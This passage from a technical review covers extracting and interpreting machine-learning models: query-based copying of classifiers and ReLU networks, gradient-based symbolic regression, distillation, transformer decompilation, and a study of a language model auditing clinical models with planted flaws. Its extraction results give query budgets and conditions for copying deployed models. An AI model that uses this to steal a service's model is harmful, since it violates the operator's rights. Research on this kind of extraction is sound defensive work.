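| Nursery applications, nearest neighbours | 69.0 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Average of all 30 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 80.1 |

Cutpurse did 6.9 points better than Autolycus on datasets with numeric inputs but 2.5 points worse on purely categorical ones, where "just beyond an edge" has no real meaning. It could also do worse than Autolycus with a budget of only 100 queries, because bisection and the varied inputs used up more than half of them.

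These results are weak evidence of the limits of query access, because Cutpurse trains its copies only on labels, although the service also returns probabilities. The crop model has seven inputs and 17 classes. If it is an ordinary multinomial logistic regression, the log of the ratio of any two class probabilities is linear in the inputs, with eight unknowns. Eight well-placed queries with exact probabilities would therefore recover the whole model, whereas Cutpurse reached 91.6% with 1,000. However, Cutpurse also works on classifiers for which no such equations exist.

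### What counts as a query

Magara and colleagues count queries as the earlier Autolycus study did, assuming that the explanation supplied with each prediction requires no extra queries. This favours Autolycus, but Cutpurse still does better on average. Someone who has only query access and computes LIME or SHAP independently would need far more queries, because both methods query the model on many altered versions of a case. If each explanation took 500 evaluations, 100 explained predictions would require 50,100 evaluations instead of 100.

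In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) ask researchers to state whether they count requests to the service or evaluations of the model. They also recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries, since a single final figure doesn't show whether an explanation saved ten queries or millions. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers should keep everything else in the comparison the same, as Magara and colleagues did in their tests of rankings and edges.

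A fidelity curve still depends on the test inputs. For the three-input example with uniform test inputs, equation solving reaches 99.9% fidelity after four queries, and the curve may then stay flat for thousands more, which can look like complete recovery. Oksuz and colleagues warn that a surrogate with high fidelity on ordinary test cases can miss branches of a tree that those cases never reach, and they prefer to add uniformly sampled inputs when someone claims to have recovered a model's full function. In the three-input example, even a uniform test set could miss the corner if it is small.

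### Recovering a neural network

A method similar to equation solving works on ReLU networks. The score of such a network is made of linear pieces, and its slope changes only where a hidden unit switches on or off. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) showed in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that queries around these switching points can reveal the weights. They used roughly 3 million queries to copy a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, and the copy's largest error on any input was less than one ten-millionth. An earlier method by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on a network of the same size, and the resulting copy's largest error was about 34.

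The weights can be recovered only up to symmetries, so the copy computes the same function as the original but may have different weights. For example, swapping two hidden units doesn't change the output, and neither does doubling the weights into a unit while halving the weight out of it.

The result holds under six conditions:

- The person querying knows the number of layers and their sizes.
- The network accepts any input, however unrealistic.
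- It returns its raw output, not just a label.
- It computes with 64-bit precision.
- It has a single output.
- All its hidden units are ReLUs.

Carlini and colleagues consider only the last condition essential to their approach. But the freedom to choose any input matters a great deal, as a variant of the three-input example shows:

score = 4x1 − 2 − 40·max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2.9)

This network has one hidden unit that is active only in a corner occupying 1/6,000 of the cube, so random queries would usually miss it. But the unit switches on along a plane that extends beyond the cube. If x2 and x3 stay at 0.5, the slope changes from 4 to −36 at x1 = 1.9, which is outside the cube. Because the builder knows that a ReLU unit behaves the same way all along its plane, a change found there also shows what happens in the corner. A lender's service that rejects inputs above 1 would prevent such queries.

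Several papers prove that some networks can be recovered with a manageable number of queries. For networks with one hidden layer, the bound on queries in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) grows roughly with the number of inputs times the number of hidden units. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021) extends exact recovery to two hidden layers, under assumptions about the weights. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) report a method whose query count and running time grow polynomially with the network's size, and apply it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

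This seems to contradict Berner and colleagues' proof that some ReLU networks take exponentially many queries to copy accurately everywhere. Both can be right if the extraction methods don't work on the hardest networks. In a deep network, later units can switch on only within a small, enclosed region, so they don't affect the answers to queries outside it. The methods' success on trained networks suggests that these networks usually don't have such units, but any particular one might. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that theory can't yet quantify the limits of extraction under different constraints.

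Researchers are also relaxing the other conditions. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) claims the first recovery of equivalent ReLU networks from labels alone, under a broader definition of "equivalent". The title of *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) suggests that researchers are still discussing how label-only recovery scales. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) continues the work on label-only recovery, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the first condition in the list.

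Methods that do not need to know a network's layer sizes are still far from handling a classifier of unknown type, because they all rely on the flat pieces and switching planes of ReLU networks. The score of a boosted-tree model changes only in jumps, so the same measurements would reveal nothing about its rules. The score in the three-input example also jumps, at the edge of the corner, and has the same slope on either side. Someone who wrongly assumed a ReLU network and found no change of slope would return 4x1 − 2, as the linear method does after four queries.

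Even a perfect recovery produces weights rather than an explanation. The copy of the digit network is a list of about 100,000 numbers, and the person who extracted it is in the same position as if the operator had given them the model's internals.

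## Methods that read gradients, hidden units and weights

Someone with access to a classifier's internals can use its gradients, hidden units and weights as well as its outputs. However, most methods that use these internals still run the network on a sample of inputs, so they can miss some of the behaviour that query-based methods miss.

### Why gradients point the same way

Wetzel fits a formula to the directions of a network's gradients (the slopes of its score along each input) and ignores their lengths.

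He treats the score as f(x) = φ(g(x)), the network's distorted version of a simpler quantity g. The chain rule gives the score's gradient:

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) · ∇g(x)

At any point x, φ′(g(x)) is a single number that scales the gradient of g, so if φ is increasing, the gradients of f and g point in the same direction.

For example, let g = x1² + 2x2² and f = g³. At (1, 0.5), the gradient of g is (2, 2) and the gradient of f is (13.5, 13.5). Dividing either gradient by its length gives (0.71, 0.71). A search that compares these normalised gradients can find x1² + 2x2² without reproducing the cube.

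Using normalised gradients suits classifiers because labels don't determine φ. For example, 4x1 − 2 and 40x1 − 20 both have the normalised gradient (1, 0, 0). A surrogate fitted to the score has to reproduce the distortion φ as well as g, which can take a long formula. However, normalised gradients also discard the scale and the threshold, and they can't distinguish x1 from x1³ when x1 is positive. Wetzel recommends recovering the discarded information by separately fitting the score as a function of the formula's value, which is easy because the fit has only one variable.

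He also argues the converse, that two functions with parallel gradients everywhere must be functions of each other. The proof has a gap because it assumes that the ratio of the gradients' lengths depends only on g. Suppose x1 runs from −1 to 1 and g = x1², while f is x1² for negative x1 and 2x1² for positive x1. Their gradients have the same direction everywhere, but f is 1 at x1 = −1 and 2 at x1 = 1, although g is 1 at both points. The argument works when the inputs that share a value of g form a single connected curve or surface. A builder can check for this problem by plotting the score against the formula, which in this example would show two branches.

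### From gradients to a formula

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Train a network to separate two classes, then remove the sigmoid from its output. Someone who wants to interpret an existing network can skip the training.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at each training case and scale it to length one. Leave out cases to which the network gives a probability below 0.0001 or above 0.9999, because the sigmoid is almost flat there and training has little effect on the score.
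3. Search for a formula whose own normalised gradients match the network's.

The error in the third step is the average squared distance between the two normalised gradients. For a single case, it equals 2 − 2·cos(angle between them), which is 0 if they point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they point in opposite directions. The search uses PySR's engine, which combines the inputs and constants using arithmetic, sines and exponentials, and returns a list of formulas in which the longer ones are more accurate.

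The method works best on smooth networks. Wetzel found that ReLU units, whose slope jumps when they switch on, cause errors in the gradients, so he used smoother units. His networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. With two inputs, such a network has about a million parameters, even when the rule behind the data is as short as x1² + 2x2² > 1.

### Six known decision formulas

In the first six experiments, Wetzel drew 10,000 cases from uniform distributions, labelled them with a known formula and added 1% noise. He then trained a network on each dataset and applied the method to it. For comparison, he used the same search engine without a network to look for a formula that separates the labelled cases. He calls this symbolic classification.

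| Experiment | Formula behind the labels | Formula from the network's gradients | Direct symbolic classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1² + 2x2² > 1 | x1² + 2x2² | Recovered |
| 2 | x1² + 3x1x2 + 2x2² > 5 | −0.712x1 + x2 (as printed) | Failed |
| 3 | x1² + sin(x2 + x3) > 1 | x1² + sin(x2 + x3) | Recovered |
| 4 | e^(x1 − x2) − πx3 > 1 | e^(x1 − x2) − 3.125x3, after rescaling | Recovered |
| 5 | x1·e^(−0.5(x2² + x3²)) > 0.2 | x1·e^(−0.479(x2² + x3²)) | Failed |
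| 6 | x1x2/((x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)²) > 1 | x1x2 − ((x3 − x4)² + (x5 − x6)²) | Failed |

By Wetzel's count, the gradient method recovered the exact form in four experiments and a very good approximation in two, presumably experiments 2 and 6. Direct classification recovered three of the six.

Wetzel's Experiment 2 contains an error. Wetzel says that dividing the printed formula, −0.712x1 + x2, by 0.712 and squaring the result gives x1² + 2.81x1x2 + 1.97x2², which is close to the true formula. But these steps give a middle term of −2.81x1x2. The stated result follows from 0.712x1 + x2, so the minus sign in the printed formula is probably a misprint.

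Even with the sign corrected, the network's formula amounts to a straight line, because squaring a positive quantity adds no information under the method's own definition. The true formula factors into (x1 + x2)(x1 + 2x2), which no function of a single weighted sum can equal. The straight line still fits well when both inputs are positive, because the direction of the true formula's gradient barely changes there. The true formula's slope along x2 is between 1.33 and 1.5 times its slope along x1, and the line's ratio is 1.40.

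In experiment 6, the search replaced a division with a subtraction, and Wetzel suggests that it found a Taylor approximation. A simpler explanation is that both formulas give the same boundary, since a ratio of positive numbers exceeds 1 exactly when the numerator minus the denominator exceeds 0. The formulas differ only away from the boundary. For example, 2/1 and 4/2 are equal, but 2 − 1 and 4 − 2 are not. The labels record only which side of the boundary a case is on, so the network could have learned either quantity. The subtraction may therefore describe the network correctly, even though it isn't the formula that produced the labels. Comparing the result with the labelling formula tests its accuracy, but testing its fidelity would require comparing it with the network's scores.

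Wetzel gives several plausible reasons for the advantage over direct classification. A gradient gives the search information at every case, while labels correct a formula only at cases it misclassifies or nearly misclassifies. The network also smooths out noise in the labels, and the direct search has to use part of its formula for the threshold.

The formula reported from each list is the one closest to the known answer, but someone with an unfamiliar network has no known answer to compare against. The right formula was often where the error dropped most steeply as formulas got longer, which gives a user some guidance. In experiment 5, however, the right formula was on a flat part of the list, so this rule would have missed it.

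### Experiment 7 and what copying can show

The seventh experiment has four inputs. In one class, x1x2 and x3x4 are both above 1, and in the other, both are below 1. The rules x1x2 > 1, x3x4 > 1 and x1x2 + x3x4 > 2 therefore all classify the noise-free data perfectly.

Direct symbolic classification returned x1x2. The gradient method returned x1x2 + x3x4 for the network. The network's score correlated strongly with this sum but only weakly with either product. Wetzel concludes that replicating a network differs from interpreting it.

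The experiment doesn't test replication, though, because the symbolic classifier learned from the labels in the data rather than from the network's outputs. The result shows only that two models trained on the same data can rely on different quantities. A surrogate learns from the network's outputs, which can be used to distinguish the two rules.

One query can be enough to distinguish the two rules. At (1.5, 1, 0.2, 1), x1x2 is 1.5 and x3x4 is 0.2. The rule x1x2 > 1 puts this case in the first class, but the sum rule puts it in the second, because the sum is 1.7 and the threshold is 2. (The threshold of 2 is an assumption, because the gradient method doesn't recover thresholds.) Someone who can see the network's scores doesn't need a case outside the training data. Moving from (1.5, 1, 1.2, 1) to (1.5, 1, 1.6, 1) leaves x1x2 unchanged but raises the sum from 2.7 to 3.1, so a change in the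 score would rule out a formula in x1x2 alone.

Wetzel's broader objection is that a matching surrogate may depend on different features from the classifier. This also applies to surrogates that match gradients at a finite number of points. A surrogate that matched a smooth score at every input would also match its gradient at every input. Gradients of the output therefore add no information once the output is known everywhere, but they give more information per point than output values.

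### Gradients from queries alone

A builder without access to the classifier's internals can estimate the gradient at a point from d + 1 precise scores, where d is the number of inputs. They query the point itself, then query again after moving each input slightly in turn. In the three-input example, starting from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with steps of 0.001, the score changes by 0.004, 0 and 0, so the estimated slopes are 4, 0 and 0. For the 10,000 cases in experiment 7, this method would take at most 50,000 queries.

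The scores have to be precise because the changes are tiny. Near the boundary, the same step in x1 changes the probability by only 0.001, so a service that rounds to two decimals would usually return the same answer twice. A larger step produces a change that is still visible after rounding, but it measures the average slope over a wider range. With access to the network's internals, one backward pass gives all the slopes exactly, which saves many queries when there are thousands of inputs.

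Exact gradients don't solve the problem of unsampled regions, and in the three-input example they make it worse. The score is 4x1 − 2 outside the corner and 4x1 − 6 inside it, so the gradient is (4, 0, 0) in both places. The penalty can therefore be detected from a score inside the corner but not from a gradient at the same point.

Smoothing the example helps only a little. Suppose each of the three conditions switches on gradually as its input rises from 0.895 to 0.905. The gradient then changes direction in a thin layer around the corner. This layer takes up 0.03% of the cube, so a sample of 10,000 cases would contain about three from it. If the formula is x1, these three cases add at most 0.0012 to the average error, so a search that favors short formulas would probably return x1. The builder could still detect the corner when fitting the score against x1, because about nine cases from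 the corner's interior would lie 4 units below the line.

### Reading a hidden unit

*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (Patel and Wetzel, 2025) applies the gradient method directly to a hidden unit, because the output mixes the effects of all the units and its gradients can't isolate one. This requires access to the network's internals.

One method uses Siamese networks, which learn to tell whether two inputs belong together. For example, each input might be a particle's position and velocity at one moment. The network converts each input into a single number. Training moves the numbers closer together when two measurements come from the same particle's path, and further apart when they come from different paths. The network receives no energy labels, but energy stays constant along a path, so the network can solve the task by computing it.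 Any one-to-one function of energy works equally well, and normalising the gradients removes this kind of distortion.

| Task | Known constant quantity | Formula from the hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 matrices under a change of basis | A11 + A22 | (A11 + A22)/(−0.878) |
| The same, with equal traces | A11A22 − A12A21 | A12A21 − A11A22 |
| Particle in the potential x²/2 | v²/2 + x²/2 | v² + x² |
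| Particle in the potential x²/2 + x⁴/4 | v²/2 + x²/2 + x⁴/4 | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| Events in spacetime seen by moving observers | t² − x1² − x2² − x3² | x1² + x2² + x3² − t² |

The second row shows a way to find more than one quantity. The networks tended to learn the trace, A11 + A22, so Patel and Wetzel built a dataset in which every matrix in a comparison had the same trace. The network then learned the determinant. The reversed signs in three of the formulas mean only that the unit's value falls as the known quantity rises.

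Patel and Wetzel report that the formulas matched the known quantities in all 12 experiments. As in the classifier experiments, they picked the closest match from a list. They also mention that some networks at first learned only a polynomial approximation. They fixed this by drawing data from a wider range, but they might not have noticed the problem without knowing the answer.

One rejected formula shows how much the range of x matters. For the fourth task, the search also proposed an expression with e^(x²) in place of x² + x⁴/2. The values of e^(x²) − 1 and x² + x⁴/2 differ by only about 0.003 at x = 0.5, but at x = 2 they are 53.6 and 12.

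The networks in these experiments had to pass all their information through one hidden unit. An ordinary classifier has no such bottleneck and may spread a quantity over many units. Wetzel states that the method can't capture information distributed in this way.

### Formulas for parts of a network

Symbolic distillation replaces whole parts of a network with formulas. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) applies it to graph networks trained to predict how particles accelerate. One part of such a network computes a message for every pair of particles, and another adds up the messages each particle receives and computes its acceleration. In physics, the forces between pairs of particles also add up to determine each particle's acceleration, so the messages might turn out to be forces.

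Working on the parts separately makes the search much easier. In an example from the paper, a relationship combines two unknown functions, each with a billion candidate formulas. Searching for each function separately means considering two billion formulas in total, instead of a billion times a billion combinations.

Whether the messages were readable depended on how the researchers trained the network. Cranmer and colleagues checked how well a weighted sum of the true force components reproduced the main message components. The table gives the R² of these fits for networks with 100 message components, networks with only as many components as spatial dimensions, and networks with 100 components and an L1 penalty that pushes unneeded ones towards zero.

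| Simulation | 100 components | Matched to the dimensions | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged particles, two dimensions | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |
| Charged particles, three dimensions | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 |
| Inverse-square attraction, three dimensions | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Springs, two dimensions | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Cranmer and colleagues write that the L1 penalty gave the strongest correlations but failed for charged particles, where matching the number of components worked. With unrestricted messages, the correlation was close to zero in every simulation. Full access to the hidden values isn't enough if nothing constrains the network to keep the quantity of interest in one place.

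When the messages were compact, symbolic regression often recovered the force law. For inverse-square attraction in three dimensions, it returned

message ≈ (0.021·Δx·m2 − 0.077·Δy·m2)/r³

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along two axes, r is the full distance and m2 is a mass. Dividing a distance by r³ gives an inverse-square force, so the form is right. The third axis is missing because this message component contains a particular mixture of the force's directions.

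The same approach produced a new formula in cosmology for the excess density around clumps of dark matter. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. In a further test, Cranmer and colleagues left out the densest fifth of the clumps during training. The network's error was 0.063 on the training data and 0.142 on the dense clumps, while the formula's was 0.081 and 0.089. The formula predicted dark matter more accurately than the network outside the training range, but because their predictions differ there, it is a poor description of the network's behavior. They had also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data, which makes a formula match the network less closely.

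Tan and colleagues have since turned symbolic distillation into a general software package, SymTorch, and replaced the matched number of components with a pruning procedure that doesn't require the dimensions to be known in advance. They name two obstacles to wider use. The search becomes intractable as the number of inputs to a component grows, and a network without a suitable structure may split one relationship across several components, so that a formula for any one of them means little by itself.

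The package fits each formula to values it records while the network runs on data the user supplies. A formula for a hidden component, like one for the output, can therefore be wrong for inputs the user never ran.

### The three-input example as a network

A network's weights don't depend on which inputs anyone has run through it. To see what they can reveal, we can write the three-input example as a small network of threshold units. Each unit outputs 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

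| Unit | Outputs 1 when | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 − 0.9 > 0 | 0 |
| h2 | x2 − 0.9 > 0 | 0 |
| h3 | x3 − 0.9 > 0 | 0 |
| h4 | h1 + h2 + h3 − 2.5 > 0 | −4 |

The score also takes x1 directly, with a weight of 4, and a constant of −2:

score = 4x1 − 2 − 4·h4

Someone who reads the weights can find the corner, its exact edges and the size of the penalty without making any queries. h4 lowers the score by 4. It needs a sum above 2.5, so all three of the other units must be on, and their weights show that this happens when every input exceeds 0.9.

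Recording hidden values is less reliable. If none of the sampled inputs fall in the corner, h4 is 0 in every record. Symbolic distillation would replace it with the constant 0, and the gradient of h4 would be zero at every sampled point, so the unit would look unused.

Reading weights by eye works here because the network has four hidden units and each has a simple meaning. In a trained network, a large output weight doesn't show that a unit matters. If the constant in h4 were −3.5 instead of −2.5, its weight would still be −4, but the unit could never switch on, because h1 + h2 + h3 is at most 3. To check that a unit can switch on, a reader has to trace its inputs back through all the earlier layers. A layer of 1,000 on-off units has 2^1000 conceivable patterns, though many may be impossible. A trained network could also build the corner from hundreds of units with small weights, none of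 which would stand out.

### A program derived from weights

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automate part of this work for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention heads gather information from earlier positions in a sequence of symbols, and other layers transform the result at each position. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to these parts.

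The first step translates the weights into a program in a dialect of RASP. If a normalising operation inside the network can be replaced by a linear one, the program computes exactly the same function as the network. This step doesn't depend on any sample of inputs. However, every path through the network becomes a separate variable, so the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines.

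The second step removes lines and replaces complicated operations with simple ones, while checking that the program still agrees with the network. Both programs shrank to three lines. They compute each character's share of the string and predict the character with the largest share.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on short inputs and tested them on longer ones. The method produced short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks where a network could handle longer inputs, and for 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules). It failed for every network that couldn't handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues take this failure as evidence that such networks don't contain a short algorithm, but they accept that the method can also fail when one exists, for instance if the normalising operation can't be made linear.

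The second step depends on sampled inputs again. Huang and colleagues count a shortened program as faithful if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of randomly drawn inputs, and they choose the shortest program that passes. Under this rule, someone simplifying the threshold network above would delete h4, because doing so leaves the labels unchanged for 99.9% of uniform inputs. The readable program would therefore omit the corner. The exact translation would include it, but nobody could read such a translation of a large network.

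The networks in this study are small, and each performs one task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple program, though it might contain readable sub-programs for particular tasks.

### The same function by different mechanisms

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. Suppose a second network has two copies of h4, one with a weight of −10 and one with a weight of +6. Both copies switch on in the corner and together lower the score by 4, so the two networks agree on every input. An auditor who wants to know which applicants the classifier declines can ignore the difference, but it matters to an engineer who wants to remove the penalty. Deleting the unit with the negative weight removes the penalty in the first network but turns it into a bonus of 6 in the second.

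In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small random networks. In one, the input reaches the output through all the other units, and in the other it travels along a single path. At the chosen delay, both give every output with exactly the same probability, so no number of input-output trials can distinguish them. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network is being observed in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four.

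Trained networks with nearly the same accuracy can also differ in how many internal components their answers depend on. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained 30 networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To locate the answer inside each network, they replaced the values of some hidden units with the values those units take on another sequence, and checked whether the network then gave the answer for that sequence. The smallest set of units for which this happened more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Three language models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the answer depended on two attention heads in one model and three in each of the others.

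These measurements also rely on samples, because a language model has too many possible prompts to test them all. When He and colleagues judged claims directly from estimated success rates, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. They developed a statistical test that keeps such errors below a chosen rate, but it can require tens of thousands of interventions when a claim is close to the threshold.

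Even complete access to a network may not identify a single mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every part. Many sub-networks reproduced all the outputs on their own, and some of these had several consistent interpretations. Two different algorithms also matched the network's internal values perfectly, even when the researchers changed those values.

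Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. One option is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behavior and the effects of intervening on it. By this standard, a formula that reproduces every score would satisfy the auditor in the three-input example, but the engineer would also need to know which units to change.

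## A blinded test on clinical models with planted flaws

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, a preprint from November 2026, Liu and Yang planted a flaw in each of 24 clinical models. They asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to audit these models and eight clean ones using only queries. Astra had to write a surrogate formula for each model and list any problems, so the results show whether audits succeeded more often when the formula was faithful.

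### The models and their flaws

The data come from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. The models use 25 inputs recorded at enrolment, such as age, blood pressure and neurological deficits. Each predicts one of two outcomes: death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang trained them on patients who joined before April 1995 and kept the 7,686 who joined later for testing.

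For each outcome, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a set of gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which sums single-input curves and a few terms that each depend on two inputs. All eight models had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794. The researchers then made three copies of each model, one with each kind of flaw.

| Flaw | Change to the log-odds | Example |
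|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | 1 lower for patients who meet two or three conditions | Women who have lost half their visual field |
| Reversed direction | A risk factor's effect changes sign | Older age lowers the risk of death |
| Implausible step | 1 higher or lower above a cut point | Risk drops above age 78 |

A drop of 1 in the log-odds lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. A flaw that reverses a factor's effect subtracts twice the original effect. For example, if drowsiness raised the score by 0.8, the flaw subtracts 1.6 for drowsy patients, so drowsiness now lowers the score by 0.8.

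### How the audits worked

Astra had one tool, which ran the code it wrote. The code could submit any inputs to the model and receive the log-odds. Astra audited each of the 32 models three times in separate sessions, for 96 audits in all.

To keep the audits blind, Liu and Yang gave the models random names. Before the first run, they fixed the key and the judging rules and stopped the tool's error messages from exposing the layer of code that added the flaw. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it asked for problems of exactly these three kinds. Liu and Yang logged all 1,219 tool calls from these audits and found no attempt to look inside the tool or the model.

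A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls, and the longest took 32 minutes. The preprint doesn't report how many times Astra evaluated each model, though someone could work it out from the published logs. One call can submit thousands of inputs, so the number of calls is a poor guide to the number of queries.

### Fidelity of the surrogates

Astra could build its formulas from linear terms, products of two inputs, and hinges, which are zero up to a chosen value and then rise or fall in a straight line. An analyst also fitted a 42-term surrogate to each model's outputs on the training patients. The table compares both kinds of surrogate with the audited models on the later patients. The last two columns give the average absolute difference in log-odds.

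| Audited model | R², Astra | R², analyst | Difference, Astra | Difference, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

Astra's surrogates were closer than the analyst's for 28 of the 32 models by R² and for 29 by average difference. Near a predicted risk of 50%, a difference of 0.126 in the log-odds is about 3 percentage points, and the neural networks' 0.269 is about 7. The networks were harder to describe than the boosted trees, which Liu and Yang had expected to be the hardest. Two hinges close together can approximate a step in a boosted tree model, but a network may combine many inputs in ways that products of two inputs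 can't reproduce.

Astra achieved this without patient records. It made up its own inputs from a description of the variables, whereas the analyst fitted the surrogate to real patients. However, Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, including about 25 products, while the analyst's had only two interactions. Some of Astra's advantage therefore comes from longer formulas. Liu and Yang accept that such a formula can be tested but that a clinician cannot take it in at a glance.

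### Flaws found and missed

Astra reported the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models.

| Flaw | Share of patients affected | Average change in their log-odds | Audits that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | 6–13% | 1.00 | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed direction | 1–96% | 0.58–3.85 | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | 24–66% | 1.00 | 24 of 24 |

The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 out of 24, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws through queries, but they knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors, which Astra didn't have.

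All three misses were in the same model, a logistic regression for death in which visuospatial disorder lowered the risk instead of raising it. This reversal was the smallest of the eight, changing the affected patients' scores by 0.58 on average. Size may not fully explain the misses, because a reversal of atrial fibrillation in a neural network changed scores only slightly more, by 0.63 on average, and Astra always found it.

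Astra did not find flaws more often in the models it described with higher fidelity. It found all six flaws in the neural networks, which it described worst, and its only misses were in a logistic regression, the kind it described best. Its formulas for that model probably contained the flaw. The average error over the eight logistic regressions was 0.010, so the average for any one of them can't be much above 0.08. Formulas that left out the reversal would have been wrong by about 0.10 on average, because the reversal changed the scores of 18% of patients by 0.58. At least one of the three formulas must therefore have included part of the reversed effect, yet Astra didn't list it as a problem.

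A formula can also omit a flaw and still have high fidelity. The analyst's surrogates had no term for either of the subgroups planted in the logistic regressions, but their R² was at least 0.968 for every logistic regression. Astra's formulas couldn't exactly represent a subgroup defined by three conditions, because they allowed only products of two inputs. Two models had such a subgroup, and Astra still included it in its list of problems in all six audits.

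The test included few flaws that affect a small share of patients. The rarest, a reversed effect of unconsciousness, affected 1% of patients, but it changed the score by 3.85, and an auditor can find it by switching one input on and off. Each planted subgroup had to contain between 5% and 25% of the training patients, so all of them were much larger than the corner in the three-input example, which takes up 0.1% of the input space.

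The flaws were also large and of kinds named in the prompt. The results come from one language model and one much-studied trial, and the models had only 25 inputs, few enough to vary one at a time or in pairs. The results may not hold for smaller flaws, for kinds not named in the prompt, or for models with thousands of inputs.

### False alarms

Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models, and it listed 17 problems on average. Some of these may be real oddities, because "clean" means only that nobody planted a flaw. Liu and Yang had a program test each reported problem by querying the model. Of the 21 problems that Astra listed first in an audit, 6 passed the test, and for 11 the program couldn't find the reported behaviour at all.

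Across clean and flawed models, 60% of the 1,089 testable reports failed, although Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10%. In a later analysis, they found that 412 of the 655 failed reports described something present in the model but smaller than the test required, and another 79 were true for some patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of all testable reports, had no support in the model. Most reports concerned steps, which boosted trees and explainable boosting machines produce by construction.

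When Astra found the planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. This ranking helps only if someone already knows that the model is flawed. If one model in ten had a flaw like these, Astra would report problems in almost nine audits out of ten, but the first problem listed would be such a flaw in only about 11% of those audits. Liu and Yang therefore recommend that a program check each report before a person reads it.

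They also tested whether unexpected relationships in the clean models held in later patients. Of 601 that Astra listed, 11% did, compared with 6% of random pairs. Jana and colleagues treated bilirubin's weight in their COVID-19 metamodel as a discovery, and these figures suggest such claims need testing on new patients.

### The same auditor with and without weights

Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks. R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. This comparison does not test whether weights help detect flaws, because neither network had a planted flaw. Weights couldn't have revealed the planted flaws anyway, since the tool added each flaw to the model's output without changing the model.

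An earlier study by the same researchers did put the flaw in the weights. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks on simulated patients to predict death after a brain haemorrhage. One network's training data under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen when families take dying patients home. These women made up about 4% of patients, and the network's log-odds of death for them were 1.60 too low. A second network, trained on correct records, was the control.

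| What Astra received | Audits that found the subgroup | False alarms on the control |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, no tools | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Weights and a tool to run code | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Predictions and a tool to run code | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The false alarm barely exceeded the threshold for being counted as one. With the tool, Astra reported almost exactly the right subgroup under both kinds of access. Three audits are too few to rule out a real difference, since three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%.

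The choice of queries may have made the subgroup easier to find. Astra compared the network with an additive model on an artificial population in which every yes-or-no input was equally likely to be yes or no. If ages were evenly spread from 18 to 90, women farmers over 65 made up about 9% of that population, twice their share of the patients.

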